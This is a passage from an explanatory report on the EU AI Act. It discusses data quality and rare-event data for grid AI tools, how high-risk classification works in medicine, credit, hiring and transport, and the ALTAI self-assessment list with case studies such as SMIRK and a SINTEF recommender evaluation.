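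Other researchers measure data quality directly. The standards body ISO has published metrics for this, but Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) found in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* that few people use them because the standards lack instructions for computing them. The team implemented 20 of the metrics in software. Most metrics are the number of items that meet a requirement divided by the number it covers. For example, if a smart meter delivers 8,410 of the 8,760 hourly readings in a year, its data is 96% complete.

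A program can count missing readings from the data alone. To decide whether a reading is plausible, it also needs a range of expected values, which it can learn from clean reference data or get from an expert. Some metrics depend on a person's judgement, so no program can compute them. In tests, the scores fell as the team added more errors to the data, and so did the performance of models that used the data. The scores are therefore useful for spotting deterioration, but people still have to judge what score is good enough for a given purpose.

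A high score on one metric can also hide failure on another. *Metric Hub* (2026) tested a set of metrics on a large collection of heart recordings. Deliberately unbalancing the sexes lowered a measure of diversity from 2.00 (an even split) to 1.47, while the completeness of the recordings stayed at 100%. Balance is not always the right target, though. A test set in which half the homes had heat pumps would be balanced but would overstate the network company's error.

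Ready-made compliance tools offer limited help. Of the 12 checkers in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), 10 cover high-risk classification but only 5 cover Article 10.

### Can data represent events that almost never happen?

Grid tools matter most in rare situations. If a region has a major blackout once every ten years on average, five years of data have about a 60% chance of containing none. Testing is even harder, because to show with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than 1% of dangerous events, a provider needs to test it on about 300 such events without a miss. No grid operator has records of 300 blackouts, so critics can reasonably object that nobody can show that a dataset is representative of rare events.

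*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes the approach to data quality taken by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. The developer first defines the conditions in which the system is meant to work and how often each should appear in the data. The developer then has to show that the data match this distribution and that the test data cover the whole range of conditions. Simulation can fill gaps in that range, so developers don't have to wait for accidents to provide the data.

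A grid provider could do the same. For a grid with 200 lines, five levels of demand and four levels of wind, there are 4,000 cases in which one line fails and about 400,000 in which two fail. A computer can simulate all of them. There are about 26 million cases in which three lines fail, so the provider will probably have to simulate only a sample of those.

Simulated data can match the chosen distribution even if the developer chose the wrong one. A simulator also leaves out whatever its designers did not think of, such as a relay with the wrong settings, and real blackouts often involve such surprises. Engineers can test a simulator by replaying recorded disturbances, but only if the records are detailed enough. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* warns that sensors may sample too slowly to capture a fault. A reading every 15 minutes cannot show a voltage collapse that takes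 ten seconds.

The objection is therefore right about measured accuracy, since a provider cannot reliably state how often its tool will fail in a real blackout. But Article 10 does not require that figure. It requires data that are sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose, and it allows for gaps, which the provider must identify and address. For a tool that mainly manages everyday congestion, it may be enough to simulate the rare cases, mark them as simulated in the instructions and warn operators when conditions go beyond what the provider tested. If a tool's only purpose is to predict blackouts, the gap affects everything the tool does, and the provider may have to conclude that it cannot yet support that purpose.

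### Access to grid data

More records would help, but a provider may be unable to get them. A small vendor that needs data on ice storms has to ask grid operators, who can refuse. The Florence School of Regulation notes that the AI Act neither grants nor restricts access to energy data, because it is a product-safety law. Article 10 therefore requires the vendor to use suitable data but gives it no right to obtain that data.

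The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 17 July, attributes this problem to legal uncertainty, high transaction costs and the lack of common arrangements for secure access. To address it, the proposal would amend the Electricity Market Regulation in two main ways that are relevant here.

First, transmission and distribution operators would have to exchange the grid data they need to run the system efficiently and securely. Depending on the use, this could include network layouts, live measurements, outage records and forecasts. Operators could share personal data only when anonymised data were not enough.

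Second, within about a year of the law's entry into force, operators would have to set up a framework for reusing grid data to develop and test new technology, including AI. Each operator could choose whether to take part. Two European associations of grid operators would draft the framework's rules on governance, intellectual property, security and testing, and the Commission would give an opinion on them. The Commission could also set binding technical requirements for participants, for example on data formats and secure processing. Any European grid operator could ask to use the resulting tools.

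The proposal would help with rare events in particular. If ten operators each have one major blackout every ten years, together they record about one a year. But the records would come from ten different grids, and under Article 10(4) a provider would still have to show that they suit the grid where its tool will run.

The small vendor might gain little from the proposal, because operators would have to cooperate with research organisations and industrial suppliers, but no individual company would have a right to the data. Beckstedde, de Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for electricity grid data exchange and reuse*, list other questions that the proposal leaves for later, including who pays for the framework, who owns the resulting AI models and who is responsible if one causes harm. Parliament and Council have not yet adopted the proposal, so providers preparing for December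 2027 cannot count on it and will have to negotiate access to data themselves.

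## How the duties change in medicine, credit, hiring and transport

The same type of model can forecast tomorrow's electricity demand or estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan, and in both cases a person uses the number to make a decision. The loan score is high-risk under the AI Act but the demand forecast normally isn't, because Annex III lists scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, whereas its electricity entry covers only safety components. Diagnostic software, trains and aircraft enter the high-risk class through the laws on those products instead.

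### Why a human decision does not change the class

In credit and hiring, as on the electricity grid, a tool's risk class depends on its purpose. The purpose of a CV score is to rank applicants, whether or not a recruiter reads it before deciding.

A provider that relies on the exemption in Article 6(3) can still point to human involvement, but only as evidence that the tool does little. Software that files CVs in a searchable database can qualify, because the recruiter does all the evaluating. It no longer qualifies if it also scores each CV for suitability.

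Most credit and hiring scores do not qualify for the exemption because it excludes profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or economic situation. A regional demand forecast is not profiling because it does not evaluate individuals.

For the European Commission, it is also enough that a hiring tool "appreciably influences" the decision, even if it doesn't determine the outcome. One of its examples is a background check that labels some applicants "high risk". A person formally reviews every file, but a recruiter with hundreds of applications may drop those applicants before opening their files. The Commission's experiment with recruiters and bank staff supports this approach, since the AI's advice changed participants' choices overall even though they ignored most of it.

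### Medicine: when a diagnostic aid needs outside assessment

A diagnostic aid is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a third party to assess it. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. All three classes require assessment by a notified body, so software that looks for signs of a stroke on a brain scan is high-risk. Software that only allocates hospital beds is normally not a medical device.

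The European Commission notes that the AI Act keeps this classification unchanged, so a device does not move to a higher class just because it contains AI.

Medical device law accounts for the harm that wrong information can do to a patient even when a doctor makes the decision. The draft guidelines on infrastructure are more lenient. They place an outage warning system outside the high-risk class partly because it only informs an operator. If the medical device test applied to the grid, a system whose failure to warn could contribute to a fatal blackout would probably need outside assessment.

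**Combining the two files.** In June 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board published joint guidance on how the AI Act and medical device law fit together. It is not binding and predates the 2026 amendment. A manufacturer can keep one set of technical documentation and one quality management system for both laws, and can build the AI Act's tests into the work it already does for device law. For example, one study of 2,000 scans could measure how often the software finds the disease, which the device file needs. The same study could compare results by age group and type of scanner, which helps to show that the data are representative.

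The notified body then checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment. Under the amended Article 43, a body that already assesses devices can do this immediately if its independence and competence have been checked against certain requirements of the AI Act. It must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the amendment's entry into force, by late January 2028. Under the same article, devices that also appear in Annex III, such as some emergency triage tools, follow the device procedure, so their manufacturers need only one assessment.

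Under Article 2(13), the 2026 amendment also lets the Commission limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a product law in Section A of Annex I already gives equivalent or higher protection. The limitation must not reduce the overall level of protection. Risk management is a likely candidate, because medical device manufacturers already have to do it. Data governance is less likely, because device law has nothing as detailed as Article 10 on training data. Hospitals keep their duties as deployers because the Commission's power does not extend to Article 26.

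The Commission has to adopt these rules by 2 August 2027. Parliament and Council then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. A manufacturer may therefore not know which duties it can skip until February 2028, six months before those duties start.

IDx-DR looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and is meant for clinics without an eye specialist. It contains separate detectors for the kinds of damage that specialists look for, such as small haemorrhages. The clinic is told either to refer the patient to a specialist or to repeat the test in a year, and doesn't see a probability. To control data quality, the software checks each photograph and asks the operator to retake poor ones.

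Abràmoff and colleagues tested the software in 2018 on 900 patients at ten American primary-care sites, comparing its results with diagnoses from an independent reading centre. It detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and cleared 91% of the others. Specialists see the patients it refers, so they can correct false alarms. Nobody routinely checks the patients it clears, so a missed case may go unnoticed until the next test. Similarly, a control-room reviewer who sees only the alarms may not notice problems the software misses.

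### Credit: which scores count

The entry on credit covers tools that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning human beings as opposed to companies. The European Commission includes scores for mortgages and consumer credit. It also includes scores that a credit agency passes on to landlords or telephone companies, even though the agency doesn't make the final decision. It leaves out:

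- scores for companies, even when the owner personally backs the loan
- tools whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, such as forged payslips
- valuations of collateral, such as a house
- credit for purposes it considers non-essential, such as holiday loans and premium credit cards
- monitoring of existing loans for the bank's own risk management.

A lender could therefore score a €3,000 holiday loan with a tool that has no high-risk duties. The same tool becomes high-risk if its provider also intends it for ordinary consumer credit, and the provider must prove that it has no such intention. The exclusion for monitoring is reasonable while the bank only uses the results to track its own exposure. The exclusion is harder to defend if the bank cuts a customer's overdraft because of an early warning.

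Large banks may use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Banking law then requires them to use those models in their lending too (the "use test"), so that they don't keep a separate model that understates risk just for the regulator. A recital of the AI Act says that capital models are not high-risk. Under the European Commission's narrow reading of this recital, a system used for both purposes is high-risk, but if a bank uses two separate systems, only the one that scores applicants is.

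The Commission considers that this remains true when the scoring system takes the capital model's output as an input. This view is hard to reconcile with its general rule that components which jointly influence a decision count as one system. The draft leaves the boundary to case-by-case assessment, so a bank that splits its model in two should document what each part contributes to a loan decision.

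Under the AI Act, a bank that complies with the EU's rules on internal governance in finance is treated as having fulfilled most of its quality management duties and its duty as a deployer to monitor the system. It must still set up the Act's risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. In November 2025, the European Banking Authority published a comparison of the two regimes for credit scoring. The Authority found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, though it expected banks to need some effort to combine the two.

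The two regimes may protect different people even though they don't contradict each other. Suppose a bank's model predicts 3,300 defaults among 100,000 borrowers, and exactly 3,300 occur.

| Borrowers | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 long-term residents | 2,700 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 recent immigrants | 600 | 300 |
| Total | 3,300 | 3,300 |

A credit model can predict a bank's total losses accurately and still rate recent immigrants as twice as risky as they are. Some of them will then pay more for a loan or go without one. Banking supervision may miss this error because it mainly protects the bank's solvency, but Article 10 requires the model's provider to look for it.

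SCHUFA, the credit agency involved in one of the two court rulings on credit scores, has designed a new score based on twelve criteria, such as past payment problems and the age of a person's oldest credit card. People earn points for each criterion, and the total lies between 100 and 999. They can see these points, which explain the actual calculation instead of giving a post-hoc estimate. They can also spot wrong entries and have them corrected, which adds a check on data quality. The lender remains responsible for oversight and can weigh the score against other evidence.

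A score this simple may not be an AI system under the Act. The European Commission points out that the Act covers only automated decision-making systems that meet its definition. A score could fall outside it if people set the points by hand and no model learns them from data, which gives lenders another reason to consider a readable model.

### Hiring: similar software on both sides of the line

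The recruitment entry is broad and covers targeted job advertisements, which appear before anyone applies. The table pairs examples from the European Commission's draft. The tools on the right either fall outside the entry or qualify for the exemption.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Ranks candidates by how well they fit a job | Organises CVs in a searchable database |
| Chooses the required skills itself, then scores CVs against them | Turns a recruiter's own list of requirements into a job description |
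| Shows a vacancy to selected users based on their characteristics | Promotes the employer without mentioning a vacancy |
| Labels applicants by risk after a background check | Confirms a professional licence in an official register |
| Recommends candidates to a recruiter | Recommends vacancies to a candidate, who alone sees the results |

The last pair could use the same matching algorithm, but they differ in who controls the output. A recruiter can use it to exclude someone, whereas a candidate can ignore it.

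Tools that manage people after they are hired have their own entry, which could affect energy companies. Suppose a network operator uses AI to send repair crews to faults. If the tool considers only who is available and nearby, it falls outside the entry. If it gives the best-paid night jobs to crews with high performance ratings, it allocates tasks based on individual behaviour and is high-risk. The operator could then have high-risk duties for its personnel planning tool but none for its load forecasting tool.

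Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers, in this example the repair crews, and their representatives. External applicants are not yet workers, so they depend on the separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them.

The American company HireVue sells software that scores recorded job interviews, a use that the draft classes as high-risk. Recruiters receive scores for job-related skills and can watch the recordings. To control bias, the company compares scores between groups and removes inputs that contribute to unfair differences. It announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces because this added little to what the software could predict from speech. A system that inferred applicants' emotions from their faces could now fall under the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces.

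Letting recruiters watch recordings is weak oversight if they only watch those with high scores. As with the eye test, an employer would have to review a random sample of low-scoring applicants to find those the tool wrongly rejects.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to score people's credit or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. It applies only to Annex III systems, except those used in critical infrastructure.

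A bank must do a fundamental rights impact assessment for its credit-scoring system, and a town council must do one for software that ranks job applicants. A private company that uses the same hiring software normally doesn't have to, and neither does a public hospital that uses a diagnostic aid classed as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

The assessment has to describe:

- how, how often and for how long the deployer will use the system
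- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- how people will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The deployer then reports the results to the market surveillance authority. For a bank, much of this work overlaps with the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. An amendment to the AI Act now lets deployers refer to that document or copy parts of it. The Commission's AI Office must develop a template for a questionnaire, including an automated tool, but the amendment sets no deadline.

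A template should save time, though it could encourage box-ticking. A bank could truthfully write that a loan officer reviews every refusal, even if it has never checked whether loan officers catch wrong scores. A good template would require evidence that reviewers catch such errors.

### Road traffic: a broader idea of safety

Road traffic shares an Annex III entry with electricity, so a tool must again be a safety component that a critical entity uses. But the European Commission's road examples apply this condition more generously than its electricity examples do. The high-risk ones include:

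- a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights
- a system that links water levels to the management of locks when there is a risk of flooding
- a translation tool for control-centre staff and drivers
- a traffic control system that communicates with vehicles and gives some road users priority.

A platform that analyses traffic flow without changing any signals is not high-risk, and neither is a system that predicts when roads need maintenance.

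The Commission says that a failure of the communicating system could cause gridlock and delay ambulances, and calls this a direct and immediate risk. Yet it finds no direct link between forecasting grid imbalance and harm. The translation tool is even further from physical harm, since it only passes on information. The exclusion of predictive maintenance is also odd, because the Commission's own list of safety functions includes detecting a need for maintenance that prevents harm. The final guidelines should apply the same standard to both sectors.

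### Rail, aviation and machinery: duties through sector law

Cars, trains, ships and aircraft come under Section B of Annex I, so the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 apply to them only through the rules for each sector. According to the European Commission, a train's AI system for monitoring speed limits and preventing collisions is a safety component, and so is a lane assistant that could steer a car into another car, even if the manufacturer sells it as a convenience.

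Annex III's infrastructure entry covers road traffic but not railways or air traffic. A system that controls traffic lights can therefore be high-risk through Annex III, but a tool that advises a railway dispatcher which of two delayed trains should go first is high-risk only if it needs third-party assessment under rail law.

The 2026 amendment also moved machinery to Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the relevant requirements for high-risk systems and ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Until the sector has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

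The amendment is weaker for aviation. The Commission already has to take the AI requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules under certain articles of the civil aviation regulation, and the amendment extends this duty to seven more articles. It sets no date for those rules and doesn't require equivalent protection.

ACAS X warns pilots of an imminent collision. The pilot hears an instruction such as "Climb, climb" and sees which vertical speeds to fly, but gets no reasons. Engineers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance, stored it in a table, and tested it on simulated encounters based on radar recordings. Whether such a table counts as AI under the Act is debatable, but the system shows how differently aviation treats oversight.

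Under EU flight rules, pilots must follow a collision warning system's instruction at once, even if air traffic control says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The rule reflects experience such as the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, which killed 71 people after one crew followed the controller instead of the warning. The system's advice works only if both crews follow it. People control the system mainly by testing it beforehand and investigating incidents afterwards.

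### Sector rules or one law for all

The best argument for sector rules is that sector authorities know how often people should override a system. Article 14 requires that people be able to disregard a system's output, "as appropriate and proportionate". An aviation authority knows that a pilot with seconds to react should almost never disregard ACAS X, whereas a bank supervisor would want loan officers to overrule their system regularly. Sector rules also avoid duplication. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union justify the change for machinery by citing the risk of overlap between the two laws and the need to simplify the rules.

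The argument for one horizontal law is that people deserve the same protection wherever they encounter AI. The two institutions make this argument in another recital, which states that the AI Act addresses specific risks such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and complements product laws "without duplicating them". If so, the overlap is smaller than manufacturers claim. Product laws mainly address injury, so the people drafting them may not consider whether a car's pedestrian detector works as well for wheelchair users as for people on foot. Article 10 requires providers to look for such biases, but it will affect car manufacturers only through the rules for cars.

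*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an unofficial guide to the amendment, concludes that it moves the protection for machinery rather than removing it. That is fair for manufacturers, because the new rules have a deadline and prescribed contents, but less true for companies that use the machines. As Article 2(2) is worded, the deployer duties in Article 26 don't apply to Section B products, and the Machinery Regulation doesn't have to reflect them. A factory that runs an AI-controlled machine may therefore have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent person to oversee it.

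The dispute matters most for medicine. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B too, as part of a revision of device law, but the July 2026 amendment left them in Section A. Article 2(13) is the better solution for these devices because it removes a duty only after the Commission has identified an equivalent one. Moving them to Section B would remove the duties first and rely on later rules to restore them. Sector authorities should decide how to test a system and when a person should override it. The minimum requirements on data, transparency and oversight should stay the same across sectors, with a fixed date for each to adopt them.

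Credit and hiring show why a law that applies across sectors is needed. No EU product law covers hiring software, and banking law was written mainly to keep banks safe.

### Route, date and assessor in each sector

The dates in the table apply to new systems and to older ones whose design changes significantly.

| Sector | Route into the high-risk class | Start of duties | Assessor before marketing |
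|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Annex I, Section A: a device that needs third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 | Notified body, as part of the device assessment |
| Credit | Annex III: scores people's creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Hiring | Annex III: recruits or selects people | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Road traffic management | Annex III: a safety component that a critical entity uses | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
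| Rail, aviation and road vehicles | Annex I, Section B: a product or safety component that needs third-party assessment | When sector law adopts the requirements | The bodies and authorities named in sector law |
| Machinery | Annex I, Section B, since July 2026 | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation | As the Machinery Regulation requires |

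## The ALTAI assessment list and its use on sector tools

A day-ahead demand forecast is not normally high-risk under any of these routes, so its provider does not have to meet Articles 8 to 15. The utility that relies on it may still want to know how it performs on cold days and what happens to planners' skills once they stop forecasting for themselves. It can examine such questions with the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), a voluntary questionnaire suitable for AI systems of any risk class. ALTAI is useful for starting a discussion and finding missing documents, but its scores are much less reliable because people who assess the same system can reach very different results.

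### From the pilot to the final list

In June 2018, the European Commission set up an independent group of 52 experts from civil society, universities and industry. The group's Ethics Guidelines of April 2019 included a first version of the assessment list. More than 350 stakeholders took part in a pilot between June and December 2019, according to Inside Global Tech (2020), a blog by the law firm Covington. Participants could complete an online survey or send comments through an open forum, and DataEthics reports that the group also held 50 in-depth interviews with companies.

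*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the list's own website, describes how the High-Level Expert Group on AI revised the list after a pilot. The feedback concerned the list's feasibility, content, structure and fit with existing rules. The group shortened the list, removed overlapping questions and separated legal obligations from recommendations. It also added jumps that let a team skip questions made irrelevant by an earlier answer. The pilot did not establish whether AI systems become safer when their developers use the list.

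The group presented the final version of the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* on 17 July 2020. The European Commission offers it as a document and as a web tool, for deployers as well as developers.

### How a team fills it in

Before starting the questionnaire, a team should assess how the system could affect fundamental rights, for example whether it might discriminate against anyone or harm children. This assessment does not replace the impact assessment that Article 27 of the AI Act requires of some deployers.

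The questionnaire has a section for each of the seven requirements in the Ethics Guidelines, which cover:

- people's control over the system
- its reliability, safety and security
- privacy and the handling of data
- transparency
- fairness, including access for people with disabilities
- effects on society and the environment
- accountability, including audits and redress.

Hardly anyone can answer all of it alone. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends a team that includes developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will use the system. Three questions, as Inside Global Tech reproduces them, show why:

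- on transparency: "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?"
- on effects on society: "Could the AI system create the risk of de-skilling of the workforce?"
- on accountability: "Did you ensure that the AI system can be audited by independent third parties?"

Suppose a utility is buying a demand-forecasting tool. The tool's developers may believe that a chart of Shapley values explains the output, but only the planners can say whether they understand the chart. A manager has to decide how the planners will keep their skills, perhaps by making one forecast a month without the tool. The procurement officer knows whether the contract lets an outside auditor examine the model.

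The web tool marks three kinds of question by colour. Some only collect facts about the system, such as whether it learns while in use. The answers to others determine which recommendations the team receives. In the third kind, the team rates how well its organisation meets a requirement. At the end, the tool draws a chart of the seven requirements and lists its recommendations, which only the team can see.

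Nobody checks the answers, so the chart shows the team's opinion of its own work. The High-Level Expert Group on AI presents the results only as a way to find areas for improvement.

### How the list compares with Articles 9 to 15

The seven requirements overlap with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, although they divide the subject differently. The matches in the table are approximate.

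| ALTAI requirement | Closest articles | What the ALTAI questions add |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 | Whether people could mistake the system for a human (Article 50 covers this) or become too attached to it |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9 and 15 | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Privacy rights, such as withdrawing consent, which the GDPR covers |
| Transparency | 11, 12 and 13 | An explicit question about explaining decisions to users |
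| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, on bias | Access for people with disabilities, which Article 16 covers for high-risk systems |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Energy use, carbon emissions, loss of skills and effects on society |
| Accountability | 9, 11 and 12, in part | Independent audits and redress for people the system harms |

The largest addition concerns society and the environment. In the text published by Osborne Clarke, Article 1 of the Act names environmental protection among the law's aims, but Articles 9 to 15 do not require a provider to measure its model's electricity use. Measuring it can be useful. If each retraining of a forecasting model takes 50 kWh and the provider retrains it every night, the total is 18,250 kWh a year, roughly what five households use. Retraining it four times a year would take 200 kWh. A team that has to report this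 figure may also ask whether nightly retraining improves the forecasts.

The Act backs its high-risk requirements with conformity assessment, registration, incident reporting and penalties. ALTAI has none of these, and a team that answers "no" to one of its questions receives at most a recommendation.

ALTAI and the AI Act also differ where they cover the same subject. One ALTAI question is whether the team has a strategy to avoid unfair bias. A team could truthfully answer "yes" with only a two-page policy. Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine the actual data for bias and take measures against any it finds.

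### Legal status and Article 95

No law requires anyone to use ALTAI. Because it is not a harmonised standard, using it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

ALTAI is not a substitute for legal advice either. The Ethics Guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but they do not deal with the lawful part, as Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*. ALTAI answers do not affect whether a tool is classed as high-risk, so a vendor still has to decide under Article 6 whether its overload warning is a safety component.

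A vendor waiting for the Commission's final guidelines on classification could work through ALTAI in the first month of the project. Answering the questions about accuracy records, low-confidence results and the system's limitations would help the vendor prepare documents that Articles 11 and 13 require if the tool is high-risk. The answers would also improve the tool's manual, even if it is not high-risk.

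For tools outside the high-risk class, the Act relies on encouragement. Under the European Union's *Article 95*, the Commission's AI Office and the member states must support the drafting of two kinds of voluntary code of conduct:

- **Codes for systems that are not high-risk**, whose members apply some or all of the high-risk requirements anyway.
- **Codes for any AI system**, which can cover elements of the EU's ethics guidelines, environmental impact, AI literacy, diverse development teams and the protection of vulnerable people.

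A company or an association of companies can write a code, with or without help from civil society groups and academics. One code can cover several systems with similar purposes. The European Union also encourages providers, and deployers where appropriate, to apply elements of the guidelines to all their systems (Recital 165). These provisions put duties on authorities, not companies, so a utility that ignores them breaks no rule.

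Article 95 mentions the ethics guidelines but not ALTAI. Codes of the second kind should have clear objectives and indicators to measure them, so a code whose members promised only to fill in the questionnaire would fall short of what the article describes. An association of network companies might set the objective that planners know how reliable their forecasts are on extreme days, and measure it by the share of members' forecasting tools whose manuals give a separate error figure for the coldest ten days of the year. The association could draw such objectives from ALTAI, but would have to supply the numbers itself.

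A buyer can also make parts of ALTAI binding by contract. If a utility's tender requires written answers to twenty of the ALTAI questions, a supplier that gives false answers may be in breach of contract, regardless of the Act's requirements for the tool.

### Operators' answers and early use in design

Operators of power grids, railways and air traffic control have answered the ALTAI questionnaire for specific use cases in their sectors. *Application of the ALTAI tool*, from the ADR Association, a European association for AI, data and robotics, presents their responses. One energy use case of AI4REALNET, the EU project on the same three sectors, is an assistant that helps operators manage grid congestion. Self-assessments like these can show what operators worry about, but they are not evidence of how well a tool performs, which has to be tested.

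The project's design framework, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, concludes that ALTAI needs to be specialised further for critical systems. It proposes that teams use ALTAI's questions during design, so that each question becomes a design requirement.

A team that reads ALTAI's question about de-skilling at the start of a project can require the tool to let operators enter their own plan before they see the recommendations, which keeps them in practice. If the team first reads the question when the tool is finished, it can do little more than recommend training, because adding this feature might mean redesigning the screen.

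The framework combines the questions with a method from natural disaster management, which divides a risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. If the risk is bad switching advice, a grid operator could reduce the hazard by testing the model more thoroughly, the exposure by using the tool at only a few substations at first, and the vulnerability by making sure that staff can manage congestion without it. ALTAI's own recommendations do not distinguish between these options, so the framework is more useful to a team deciding where to spend its money.

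### A test on a car's emergency brake

Borg and colleagues applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes when a pedestrian is in front of a car. When a radar detects that the car may hit something within four seconds, a neural network examines a camera image. If it recognises a pedestrian, the car brakes. The eight researchers came from software engineering, ethics and the car industry. Two drafted the assessment, two refined it with attention to ethics, and four checked it from an industrial perspective. The team imagined a supplier that sells the system to a carmaker.

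Most of the questions suited the system. Some questions about human agency, such as those on unhealthy attachment, did not, because a brake has no social interaction with the driver. Others concerned things the supplier does not control. For example, drivers may over-rely on the system unless they know when it is outside the conditions it can handle. A dashboard light could show this, but the carmaker designs the dashboard. A vendor of grid software is in the same position when its warnings have to appear on a utility's existing screens.

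The answers also depended on the version of the product. Borg and colleagues planned a first commercial version that works without a network connection and a later one that uploads camera images and radar data every night. One ALTAI question concerns ways to detect and respond to undesirable effects. Engineers can review the camera and radar data from before a mistake in the connected version, but not in the offline one. A team therefore has to repeat the assessment when the product changes and record which version each result covers.

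Even with the connected version, engineers may not find out that the system braked for nothing unless the driver presses a feedback button. If the system misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes, the recording shows the driver's reaction. Needless braking is the more serious hazard for this system, because a car behind may crash into the braking vehicle. The questionnaire led the team to a specific missing feature.

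The researchers recommended different versions of ALTAI for different stages of a product's life, adaptations for each sector, and fewer repeated questions. They also suggested that the list refer to existing safety and security standards. Their study had a favourable setting because they had helped develop the system and had its documentation. They produced one joint assessment, so the study cannot show whether separate assessors would have agreed.

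### Four assessments of one bought-in system

Researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF tested ALTAI in less favourable conditions. *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, September 2026) examines a product recommender on a Norwegian platform where people buy and sell used goods. The recommender uses people's viewing and purchase history and demographic characteristics, and the platform company had bought it ready-made.

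The three researchers specialised in human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection. They first mapped a buyer's steps through the service to agree on which part to assess. They then each tried out the human oversight section, discussed the unclear questions, and completed the whole questionnaire separately. Two senior employees of the platform company, one managerial and one technical, jointly completed a fourth assessment.

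The table shows the recommender's scores on three of the seven requirements. The scores are approximate because they come from descriptions of a chart.

| Assessor | Transparency | Fairness | Technical robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 0 | 0 | Low to middling |
| Researcher 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Researcher 3 | 3 | Below 1 | Low |
| Platform company | 4 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 |

The assessors came closest to agreement on technical robustness, which all of them scored fairly low. They disagreed most visibly about transparency, to which one researcher gave the lowest possible score and the company gave its joint highest score. The four transparency scores average 2.5, which reflects none of the assessors' opinions. A company that reported only this average would hide the most useful result, that its own staff and an outside expert disagree sharply about the system's transparency.

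Missing information explains some of the variation. The researchers had no complete description of the system's architecture, no documentation of the model or its training data, and no results from tests of performance, bias or security. The company could not fill these gaps because it had "bought standard off-the-shelf products", as its technical lead put it. The questionnaire has no "don't know" option, so the assessors had to guess. One person may treat a missing bias test as a sign that the system is unfair, while another assumes the supplier tested for bias.

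The assessors' values also differed. Tokas and colleagues point out that better documents can settle many questions about robustness, but people may disagree about fairness or benefits to society even when they know everything about a system. For instance, one assessor may object to any use of demographic data in recommendations, while another may object only if it leads to worse offers for some users.

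The study cannot separate these causes. The team wanted to reproduce a typical buyer's situation, so it did not ask the supplier for its confidential documents. A follow-up study could give several assessors a complete file on the same tool and ask others to work from the sales material alone. Better documents would be the remedy if the first group agreed much more closely than the second, and the questions would need work if both groups disagreed equally.

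A shopping recommender has little in common with a grid tool, and the researchers consider their results unreliable for energy, banking, transport and health. The scores and particular concerns do not apply to those sectors, but assessing a product without its documentation is probably difficult there too. A utility that buys a forecast as a finished service may know no more about the training data than this platform did.

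ALTAI should be most useful for tools that are not high-risk, such as ordinary forecasts, but its questions are also hardest to answer for them. Their providers do not have to supply the instructions that Article 13 requires for high-risk systems, so a utility has to negotiate for the information it needs. It should do so before signing the contract, when the provider still has a reason to cooperate.

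### E-TAI: an adaptation for energy

E-TAI, developed at the National Technical University of Athens, adapts ALTAI to the energy sector. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the energy sector* (Pelekis, Karakolis and colleagues, 2024) pairs typical energy risks with methods to reduce them, in a table for each of the seven requirements. The entries below are a small selection.

| Requirement | Risk | Method |
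|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Cyberattacks and technical faults | Staged attacks on the system; a record of every model version |
| Privacy and data governance | Smart-meter data that reveal a household's habits | Readings at intervals longer than 15 to 30 minutes |
| Transparency | Too much trust in the system | Clear information on its limits; an explanation method such as SHAP |
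| Societal and environmental well-being | Higher carbon emissions | Reports on the energy the model uses |
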